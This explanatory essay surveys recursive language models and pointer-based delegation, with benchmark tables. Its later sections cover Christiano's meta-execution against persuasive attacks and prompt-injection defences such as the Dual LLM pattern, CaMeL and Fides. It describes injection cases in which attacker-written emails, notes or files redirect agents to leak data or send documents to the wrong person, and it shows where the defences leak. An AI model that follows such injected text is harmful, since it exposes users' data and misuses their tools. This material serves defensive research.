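The system starts a Python session and stores the whole input in a variable called `context`. It gives the main model, or root, the input's length and a short excerpt from its beginning. The root then writes code to examine the input, and receives only a truncated version of anything the code prints. A function called `llm_query` sends text to another model and returns the reply as a value that the code can store. The root continues until it gives a final answer, which can be text or the name of a variable.

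Suppose the input is a list of questions, one per line, and the user wants to know how many are about places. A simple program for this might be:

```
lines = context.split("\n")
count = 0
for i in range(0, len(lines), 50):
    part = "\n".join(lines[i:i+50])
    count += int(llm_query("How many of these are about places? "
                           "Reply with a number only.\n" + part))
print(count)
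```

If there are 5,000 lines, 100 helpers read 50 each and the root reads one number. In Patchwork's terms, `context` is a locked pointer, and printing a slice of it unlocks that slice. A root that gives a variable's name as its final answer does what H does when she types `reply $a3`, so the answer can be longer than anything the root could write itself.

The design is not quite strong HCH. Python lets the code overwrite variables, so nothing guarantees that data stays fixed. In the standard setting, a helper receives the text rather than a pointer to it, so each part has to fit in the helper's context window. Zhang and colleagues also used the slowest form of eager evaluation, in which the code runs one helper at a time and waits for it to finish.

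The "recursive model" of Yang and colleagues has a similar name, but it is closer to weak HCH because it keeps its input in view. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) builds on that design and defines what H sees with a function Π, which takes the complete record of the work, x, and returns the visible part. Π must satisfy Π(Π(x)) = Π(x), so applying it to the visible part changes nothing. For Yang's model, Π returns the sub-question in progress, while other choices of Π would give a sliding window or a summary.

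### Pointers, code and helpers

Zhang and colleagues tested four main tasks:

| Task | What it requires | Input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | answering multiple-choice questions about a collection of program files | 23,000 to 4.2 million |
| BrowseComp-Plus | combining facts from several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million |
| OOLONG | working out a label for nearly every entry, then counting or comparing labels | 131,000 |
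| OOLONG-Pairs | listing pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 |

The comparison covered several ways of using GPT-5. The CodeAct agent writes and runs code but has the whole input in its window. The summarising agent condenses what it has read whenever its window fills up. The recursive model used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its helpers. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
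|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with helpers | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Recursive model without helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model with helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

CodeAct with helpers and the recursive model with helpers can both write code and call other models. The main difference is that CodeAct has the input in its window, while the recursive model refers to it by name, so comparing them is the closest the table comes to a test of pointers. The recursive model scores higher on all four tasks. On the first two, this is largely because many or all of the inputs don't fit in the window. The inputs for the other two, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, do fit, and the recursive model still scores 16 and almost 30 points higher.

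Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of pointers from the effect of code. CodeAct's code can work on the input only if the model types the relevant text into its program, whereas a variable holding the input gives the code access to all of it. Much of the pointer's value here is that code can use it to read the input.

The rows without helpers show how much the model can do with only a pointer and code. On BrowseComp-Plus it scores 88.0, compared with 91.3 with helpers. It can search for likely words and print the passages it finds, which is more like using a search box than like a tree of reasoners. On OOLONG it scores 36.0 without helpers, lower than GPT-5 reading everything directly. The labels aren't written in the text, so a keyword search doesn't find them, and a model has to read every entry. Adding helpers raises the score to 56.0, the clearest sign in the table that dividing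 up the reading helped.

Extra computation is harder to rule out. On OOLONG, the recursive model cost $0.43 per question on average, against $0.14 for GPT-5 alone, and the table doesn't include a score for GPT-5 with three attempts. On CodeQA it cost slightly less than GPT-5 alone ($0.11 against $0.13). On BrowseComp-Plus it averaged $0.99, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read the whole input once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The saving comes from leaving most of the input unread, as in lazy evaluation. A few very expensive runs also raise the recursive model's average, since its median run cost less than the plain model's.

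### A second team removes the helpers

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reran the method on three of these tasks, with and without helpers, in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026). They used the same two main models as the original paper, GPT-5 and the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. The table shows how many points each team gained or lost by adding helpers.

| Task | GPT-5, Zhang's team | GPT-5, Apple | Qwen3-Coder, Zhang's team | Qwen3-Coder, Apple |
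|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the two teams found opposite effects of helpers for both models. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, and most of these differences could easily be chance. OOLONG is the only benchmark where helpers improve the score in all four columns, and even there GPT-5 gains 20 points in one team's runs and 2.5 in the other's.

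Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion isn't the main source of the improvement. With Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, the plain model scored 20.0, handling the input through code raised the score to 53.8, and adding recursive helpers raised it to 59.8. This fits the original results, except on tasks like OOLONG that require reading every entry.

The Apple team also found that the recursive model often did worse than the plain model on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues had reported that it overtook GPT-5 from about 16,000 tokens. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks, because the Apple team added questions about documents and past conversations, and recursion helped less with these than with program files and structured data. When a question is about the tone of a long conversation, for example, the code has little to search for.

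Alizadeh and colleagues propose running the same question eight times in parallel and choosing one of the results. Their system finds the most common answer, then picks among the runs that gave it by how confident the model said it was and how briefly it reasoned. With helpers, this raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 37.1 to 59.7. By the paper's definitions, though, these runs all have the same answer, so confidence and brevity seem to matter only when answers tie, which would make the method mostly a majority vote. The comparison holds elapsed time roughly equal, but eight runs use something like eight times the computation.

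### Helpers with helpers

In the standard setting, a helper is a single model call with no Python session. Zhang and colleagues also allowed deeper trees, in which a helper gets its own session, variable and helpers. Such a helper receives a locked pointer to its part of the input.

| Levels of helpers | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
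| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5 gains most on OOLONG-Pairs, although that task has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder loses about a third or more of its OOLONG score with deeper trees. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse average at greater depth to syntax errors, which it makes far more often than GPT-5. A helper that writes its own code can make the same errors, and if it fails, it spoils its caller's result. This illustrates Ought's point that a tree must become more reliable as it grows.

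Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the method with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On a task that only requires finding one phrase in a long text, both models answered every question correctly when they read the text directly. With one level of helpers, DeepSeek fell to 85% and Kimi to 90%. With two levels, DeepSeek fell to 70% and Kimi stayed at 90%. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds with direct reading to 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two.

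On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 0 when it read the text directly and 42.1 with one level of helpers. According to Wang's notes, it had found the answers when reading directly but lost all the marks because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required short format. The improvement is therefore little evidence that helpers made it read better. Kimi scored 86.6 by itself, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. Wang used inputs of at most about 65,000 tokens, which a model that reads well has little reason to open in pieces.

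Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so the smaller differences mean little. The failures he describes are more informative. Asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek once listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The question was about numbers hidden in the input, but DeepSeek answered from memory. H in Patchwork can also reply without opening a pointer. Kimi sometimes returned the Python command that would have printed the answer. Another run spent 741.5 seconds labelling entries and rechecking its labels.

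Zhang and colleagues also found that some models gave their plan as the final answer, because the system recognises a final answer only by how the model marks it. Patchwork's typed `reply` command separates plans from answers more clearly. Qwen3-Coder also launched thousands of helpers for basic tasks until the team added a warning to its instructions. A budget is supposed to prevent this, and the team says that guardrails for these systems remain highly underexplored.

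### Who works out how to divide the task

Zhang and colleagues also tested problems that are long because of the reasoning they need, not the text. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of a set of chained problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess. As a recursive model it solved 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the instructions also explained how to divide such problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. These hints therefore improved the overall score about as much as the Python session did. Code probably accounts for much of the gain in chess and logic, because it can search through positions and cases exactly.

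DOLORES, an agent described in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), is a more direct test of the role of such hints. It breaks a question into a few lines of Python, which can contain exact computation, a call to a model for a small judgement, or a call to another copy of DOLORES. Its instructions include 5 to 10 worked examples for each benchmark, which the researchers made by writing down how they would divide similar tasks.

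The results with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, are typical. SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki test long chains of questions about invented worlds. DeepSearchQA is a research task, and Oolong-real is a version of OOLONG with real documents. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Best rival agent | Recursive language model | DOLORES | DOLORES without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 0.281 | 0.169 | 0.346 | 0.041 |
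| PhantomWiki | 0.252 | 0.160 | 0.369 | 0.113 |
| DeepSearchQA | 0.230 | 0.190 | 0.241 | 0.139 |
| Oolong-real | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.132 | 0.036 |

Across three models and four benchmarks, DOLORES beat every rival in 11 of 12 settings. Without the examples, its score dropped below every rival's on all four benchmarks in the table. Replacing the examples with a written explanation of the principles lowered scores further, so the models could follow a pattern of division but couldn't produce a good one from a description.

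In the dispute over Relay, Rohin Shah hoped that developers could work out one way of cooperating for every copy of a model. DOLORES does this successfully on a small scale, but people had to work out the method separately for each benchmark, and the researchers say it can't handle a new field that needs very different ways of dividing the work. DOLORES is therefore weak evidence that a tree of limited reasoners would find the right division itself.

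DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as its rivals on average, although each call had much less to reason about. To check whether the extra tokens explain the gain, the researchers ran the best rival on each benchmark enough times to match DOLORES's token use and took a majority vote. This changed the rival's score by at most 0.024, and DOLORES still won on all four benchmarks. The comparison is a better control than most of these studies have, but it rules out only one way of using the extra tokens. Voting over repeated runs is close to what gave Alizadeh's team its large gains. It helps when the right answer is the most common one, but a model that usually fails a question will mostly vote for wrong answers.

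*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that explicitly decides what work is worth doing next. On four benchmarks with three frontier models, the agent beat every rival with the same budget at the main budget settings. But the budget is only an upper limit, and the agent's advantage comes partly from using more of it. The agent also keeps its working notes from growing with the length of the run, so the result again doesn't separate the effect of extra computation from that of better management of what the model sees.

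Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work as a recursive model, using about 1,000 recorded runs by Qwen3-Coder on unrelated tasks. Its scores in that role rose by a median of 28.3%. In a separate test, a 4-billion-parameter model improved on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens after training on inputs of up to 64,000. This makes sense if the root's first screen mostly shows the input's length and a short extract, because a long input then looks much like a short one. Caching relies on the same similarity to reuse H's action for a list of any length.

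### Plans that name results before they exist

DOLORES can divide a question about the zip code of "the City by the Bay" into two steps. The first queries a model for the city's name and stores the answer as `y`. The second queries for the zip code of `y`. The model that writes these steps can refer to `y` without having its value, San Francisco. H did the same in Patchwork when she used `$a1` in her second question before that answer had been written.

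Two systems from 2023 let language models refer to tool results before those results exist. In ReWOO, one model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, using labels such as #E1 to stand for the results. The software then runs the tools and replaces each label with its result. Another model reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. LLMCompiler also has a model write a plan with placeholders, but it treats the plan as a graph of dependencies. Each tool call starts as soon as the results it needs are ready, so independent calls can run in parallel.

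The placeholders are locked pointers, and they reduce the number of tokens read without adding computation. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls that each return 1,000 tokens. If it reads each result before making the next call, and earlier results stay in its context, it processes 55,000 tokens of results in total. If it plans all ten calls first, one model reads all the results once at the end, for a total of 10,000 tokens.

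Neither system is lazy in the sense of saving work, because the software runs every planned call whether or not the final answer needs it. Both also share Patchwork's problem with failed answers. If the first search finds nothing, a fixed plan uses the error message as the next search query. LLMCompiler can make a new plan once results are in, which helps if the failure is visible by then.

Recursive language models extend the same idea, since a program can refer to thousands of unwritten answers in one loop and test a result before using it. But a loop written by a model can go wrong in more ways. *LCM* (2026), short for "Lossless Context Management", moves some of the control back to the software, which runs ready-made parallel operations, such as applying one question to every item of a list, in place of loops that the model writes. This is less flexible, but it guarantees that the work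 ends, and all earlier material stays retrievable.

### File references in deployed agents

Developers use pointers in products too, usually as file names. In a 2025 account of its research feature, Anthropic described a lead agent that sends several subagents to search at once. It recommended that subagents save long results outside the conversation and return only a short reference, so that the lead agent doesn't copy the text through its own window. Later that year, Anthropic described agents that keep file paths and links and load the contents when they need them. Both accounts are the company's reports about its own products, not controlled tests.

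More recently, agents have begun to delegate by writing code. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* studies a parent agent that writes and runs a script to start many subagents in parallel, and cites Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" as the most recent example in a product. Each subagent is a full agent with its own files, code and plans, whereas a helper in the standard recursive language model is a single call without tools. The subagent can therefore open a reference it receives, while the helper can use only the text that the caller includes.

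Zhang and colleagues independently measured how much a file reference helps by running two coding agents, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, once with the whole input in the prompt and once with the input in a file.

| Agent and model | Input | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
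| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | in the prompt | 12.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | in a file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | in the prompt | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

Each pair of rows uses the same agent, model and tools, so this is a cleaner test of pointers than the comparison with CodeAct. The file version scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with large gains on the two tasks where the prompt often or always overflows. The file also made Claude Code cheaper to run, and its average cost on OOLONG fell from $3.43 to $0.98 per question. The one exception is Qwen3-Coder, which scored lower on OOLONG with a file. This resembles GPT-5's lower score on a task where it had to read everything and had a variable and code but no helpers.

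With the input in a file, OpenCode using GPT-5 scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly more than the recursive language model at any depth. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored only 4.8, while the recursive model without helpers, also using GPT-5, scored 43.9. Both had a reference to the input and could run code on it. The difference probably comes from the recursive model's instructions, which tell it to look through the whole input before answering.

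## Whether unread pointers protect a reasoner from harmful text

The agents in the previous section used pointers because their inputs were too long to read. Christiano had another reason to keep text out of H's sight, which was that reading it might do harm. A clever but wrong argument or a threat could persuade H to sabotage the tree. He calls any series of messages that makes H stop cooperating an attack, where cooperating means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

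Adding more copies of H doesn't help against an attack, because copies that read the same persuasive argument all go wrong together. Extra copies do help if H misbehaves by chance once in a million days, since the rest of a large group can outvote her. Christiano calls the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification".

### The argument for small views

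Christiano proposed meta-execution as a solution in October 2016. One of his examples is an H who fails whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can tell her to avoid the phrase.

Under meta-execution, the message reaches the first H as a pointer to a list of characters. Other Hs group the characters into words, so one H sees "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire". They build up the meaning as nested pointers. The full phrase appears only if some H writes it, perhaps while asking a helper about the sentence. H can make this unlikely by choosing her wording partly at random. Instead of sending the phrase directly, an attacker has to create a situation in which the Hs will probably write it themselves, which seems a good deal harder. Christiano grants that this works only for rare phrases; nothing could protect an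 H who failed on a common one such as "one more".

Splitting every message into single words would be very slow, so he wants to alternate this process with distillation. One round teaches a model to handle a long message by reading it a sentence at a time, and a later round teaches it to handle a sentence by reading it a word at a time. To reach a high level of security, each round has to multiply the attacker's work, because adding a fixed amount would take far too many rounds.

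Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* makes the argument more precise. Suppose every question has a complexity, and H can split any question above some basic level into simpler ones. If the simplest attack on one H is more complex than that basic level, the group can split any attack into pieces too simple to be attacks.

He measures complexity by imagining that he picks questions at random. If μ(Q) is the chance of picking question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so rare questions are complex ones. Half the time, he picks a question by first drawing another question at random and then choosing one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If each question leads to N sub-questions, a sub-question S that comes up in the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on satisfies

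μ(S) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

With N = 16, S is simpler than the question it came from if more than 32 equally likely questions lead to it. For example, "Was #1 a cause of the Great Depression?" leads to the sub-question "When did #1 happen?" If 1,000 equally likely questions lead to that sub-question, it is at least 31 times as likely as any one of them, and about five bits simpler. The sub-question can come up this often largely because the pointer is locked. If H had to write out the name of the event, the sub-question would come up in far fewer places. Christiano didn't think this definition of complexity was the right one, and expected somebody could improve on it.

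The last step is to check that the simple questions are safe. Christiano estimates that one person can try about 200,000 questions a year at 30 seconds each, so ten people can try two million. He suspects that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, so a small team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

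William Saunders calculated in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs to H corresponds to about 10 words of ordinary English, and 10³⁰ to about 38. Ought's 400-character limit in Mosaic, or about 70 words, was well above the length at which Christiano felt unsafe.

### Harmless pieces that add up to harm

Seeing only a small part of a text protects H from a harmful phrase, but the harm may lie in how the parts fit together. Christiano considered an argument that convinces people although it shouldn't. Under meta-execution, no H reads the argument. Each answers questions such as "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" If one step contains the trick, another round can split that step further. But the steps may all look fine while the sequence as a whole misleads. If the argument also stays convincing however abstractly the Hs examine it, no number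 of rounds would stop it. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument which survived so much scrutiny would count as an attack.

Harm can also arise without an attacker. Suppose an H asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent, but the helper who gets the second treats the first answer as final, so she has no reason to let the user correct it. Christiano would prefer H to ask what she should do given that #1, the first answer, is her best guess about the user's values. He accepts that being sensible isn't enough and that H needs to know in advance which kinds of question are dangerous.

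One reader who responded to Christiano's request for criticisms argued that, because a tree with pointers can carry out any computation, a suitable input might act as a program that the Hs run without knowing it. Computer attackers already do something similar when they make a machine run harmless fragments of its own software in an order they choose. The reader, crediting Saunders, added that small views might make such inputs harder for the system to detect. Small views that make each H safer could therefore make the whole tree less safe.

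### Reading, replying and losing skill

Someone still has to open the pointers, so harmful text can still reach H. Suppose testing has covered the equivalent of 10⁸ random questions and found no attack. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10⁸. A run that used Christiano's full budget of 10⁹ operations could then show harmful text to H about 30 times. This estimate assumes that questions come up at random, but an attacker would try to steer the tree towards the harmful ones, so the number could be higher.

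A corrupted H can pass an attack on to others through her replies, which Saunders describes as the main danger of giving each H a large view. Locked answers slow the spread, since a reply can't influence an H who hasn't opened it. Small views limit how much of an attack fits into one reply. But an H who opens and believes a false answer will act on it, even if it is only one word long.

Small views also limit what H can do, as in the translation example, and Wei Dai argued that they might weaken her good intentions in the same way. To be helpful and keep the user in control, H relies on a sense of what people mean and what they would object to, and she may only be able to use it on a whole request. Splitting requests to keep H safe could therefore remove the judgement that made her safe. Wei Dai saw the same dilemma in Christiano's fallback of learning from outside experts, who can be corrupted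 if they read large pieces and can't contribute much if they read small ones.

Saunders thought that H's role would become so narrow that the system would no longer be learning to reason from people. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and the AI would learn that. He became more nervous about the approach. Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note.

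### Plans made from names

The nearest thing to a test of these ideas comes from software built to solve a practical problem. An AI agent that reads its user's email may follow instructions hidden in a message as if the user had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The harm is more specific than in Christiano's examples, since the attacker usually wants the agent to send private data somewhere or misuse one of its tools.

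*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Simon Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads the email, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes information between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then has the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`, and the controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display `$VAR2`. The privileged model has handled only the two variable names, much like an H in Patchwork who replies with `$a1` without opening it.

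Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that can only choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the choice is in the set and pass it on. This is a small case of Christiano's argument about checkable views, because a list of, say, five categories is short enough to check in full.

Willison's post proposes a design but reports no measurements, and he called the solution "pretty bad". The design makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes all the protection. A summary could also trick the user, who does read it, into copying private data to the wrong place.

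Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap. Willison (2025) said in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan without reading the notes. The quarantined model then looks for the address in the notes, and an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different one. The unread pointer keeps the planner from being misled, but the agent still sends the document to the wrong person because the pointer holds the attacker's address.

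Their system, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, an interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a set of rules. In the example, the address comes from untrusted notes, so the interpreter can refuse to send the document or ask the user first. The design also helps with privacy, because the company that runs the planning model never receives the user's emails.

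*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, "while maintaining comparable task performance". CaMeL's developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone must write and update the rules, and users who must approve many actions may start approving all of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features, such as a program's ability to inspect and change itself while running, make plans difficult to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data goes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

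### What hiding the data costs

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off in more detail in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their Microsoft system, Fides, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns an email, the planning model sees the trusted parts and a name such as `#read_emails_0` in place of each untrusted part.

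The planner can open a name, but then everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted text, and the rules may block its next action. To find out something without opening the email, it can put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails asks for a meeting:

| Step | The planner's action | What the planner learns |
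|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch three emails | names for their contents |
| 2 | have the quarantined model check for a meeting request, answering only yes or no | a name for the answer |
| 3 | open the answer | yes |
| 4 | have the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants | a name for the details |
| 5 | create the calendar entry from that name | that the entry exists |

Untrusted text has influenced the plan by exactly one bit. The rules can allow this while blocking an action that depends on a whole sentence from an email. But the attacker can still choose what goes into the calendar entry, and in another task an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

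Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack). To test attacks, they combined each task with every attack in its setting. The completion rates below come from runs without attacks and are simple averages of the four settings.

| What the planner can see | Rules enforced | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
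|---|---|---|---|
| everything | no | 152 | 84.3% |
| everything | yes | 0 | 41.9% |
| names only, and it can't open them | no | 0 | 46.5% |
| names only, and it can't open them | yes | 0 | 45.9% |
| names it can open or ask about (Fides) | no | 21 | 60.6% |
| names it can open or ask about (Fides) | yes | 0 | 50.0% |

The third row comes closest to testing locked pointers alone. With no rules, hiding untrusted text stopped every attack, but the agent completed little more than half as many tasks as before. Letting the planner open names recovered 14 points of task completion but also let 21 attacks succeed, which supports the objection about unlocking. With the rules on, Fides scored about 8 points higher on task completion than a planner that reads everything under the same rules. Both completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

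The zeros need some qualification. Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks. The rules had blocked some of these, and others only changed a text, without changing what the agent did or leaking anything confidential. A user who receives a falsified summary might well consider that harmful. The team also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, but outside a benchmark nobody knows in advance where an attack will appear.

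Much of the lost ability comes from tasks that require the agent to trust the text. In banking and on Slack, over 40% of the tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. One kind of banking task is to open a file and follow the instructions in it. A prompt injection works by getting the agent to do the same thing, so Fides is working as intended when it refuses.

Some of the loss comes from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up names or fetched untrusted data that it didn't need. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the names better. With the rules on, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, against 41% for GPT-4o, and across all four settings Fides with o1 beat the planner that reads everything by 16 points. Costa and colleagues say in their introduction that hiding data lowers completion by only 6.3% when the rules are off. The GPT-4o results show a drop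 of 23.7 points, so the 6.3% figure must come from a different comparison, perhaps one with o1.

One success shows a danger of deciding without reading hidden text. The user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner saw the amounts and dates, but the subject lines were hidden behind names. It judged one transaction suspicious by its size and changed the password. The rules allowed the change because the planner had never opened the subject lines.

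Fides also leaves a small leak. Its guarantee covers data that a tool call sends out directly, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. In the calendar example, anyone who can see whether an entry appears learns whether the emails contained a meeting request. Closing this leak would mean forbidding the agent almost any visible action after it reads something private.

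### A reader without powers

These systems protect the planner in a different way from meta-execution. In the dual-model design, the quarantined model reads the whole email and may well be manipulated by it. The planner is protected because the quarantined model has no tools and is limited in what it can send back. In meta-execution, the Hs who read fragments also decide what to do, so the fragments themselves have to be harmless. The results for Fides are good evidence that text can't redirect a planner that never reads it, but no evidence that small pieces of harmful text are safe to read.

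The planner in these agents also reads the user's full request and treats it as trusted, while in meta-execution even the request is behind pointers. CaMeL writes its program before any untrusted data is read, whereas a tree of Hs has to keep choosing its next question based on what it has read so far. Fides is more flexible, but its planner mostly works from names and trusted data. None of these agents has a deep tree, because the quarantined model answers directly without delegating.

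*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), which applies restricted designs of this kind to ten example applications, includes one design that looks slightly more like a tree. As Willison describes it, an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and replies only whether it is relevant. A harmful file can then affect only the answer about itself. It could still get itself sent to the accountants, which is enough for a false invoice to do harm.

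Christiano suggested a direct test of small views. A person would act as H in meta-execution, to see whether she could make good decisions without ever encountering some chosen simple idea, even when somebody designed the inputs to bring it up. He thought this would be very easy to set up with people. He had spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which made him more optimistic, but he reported no test of this kind.
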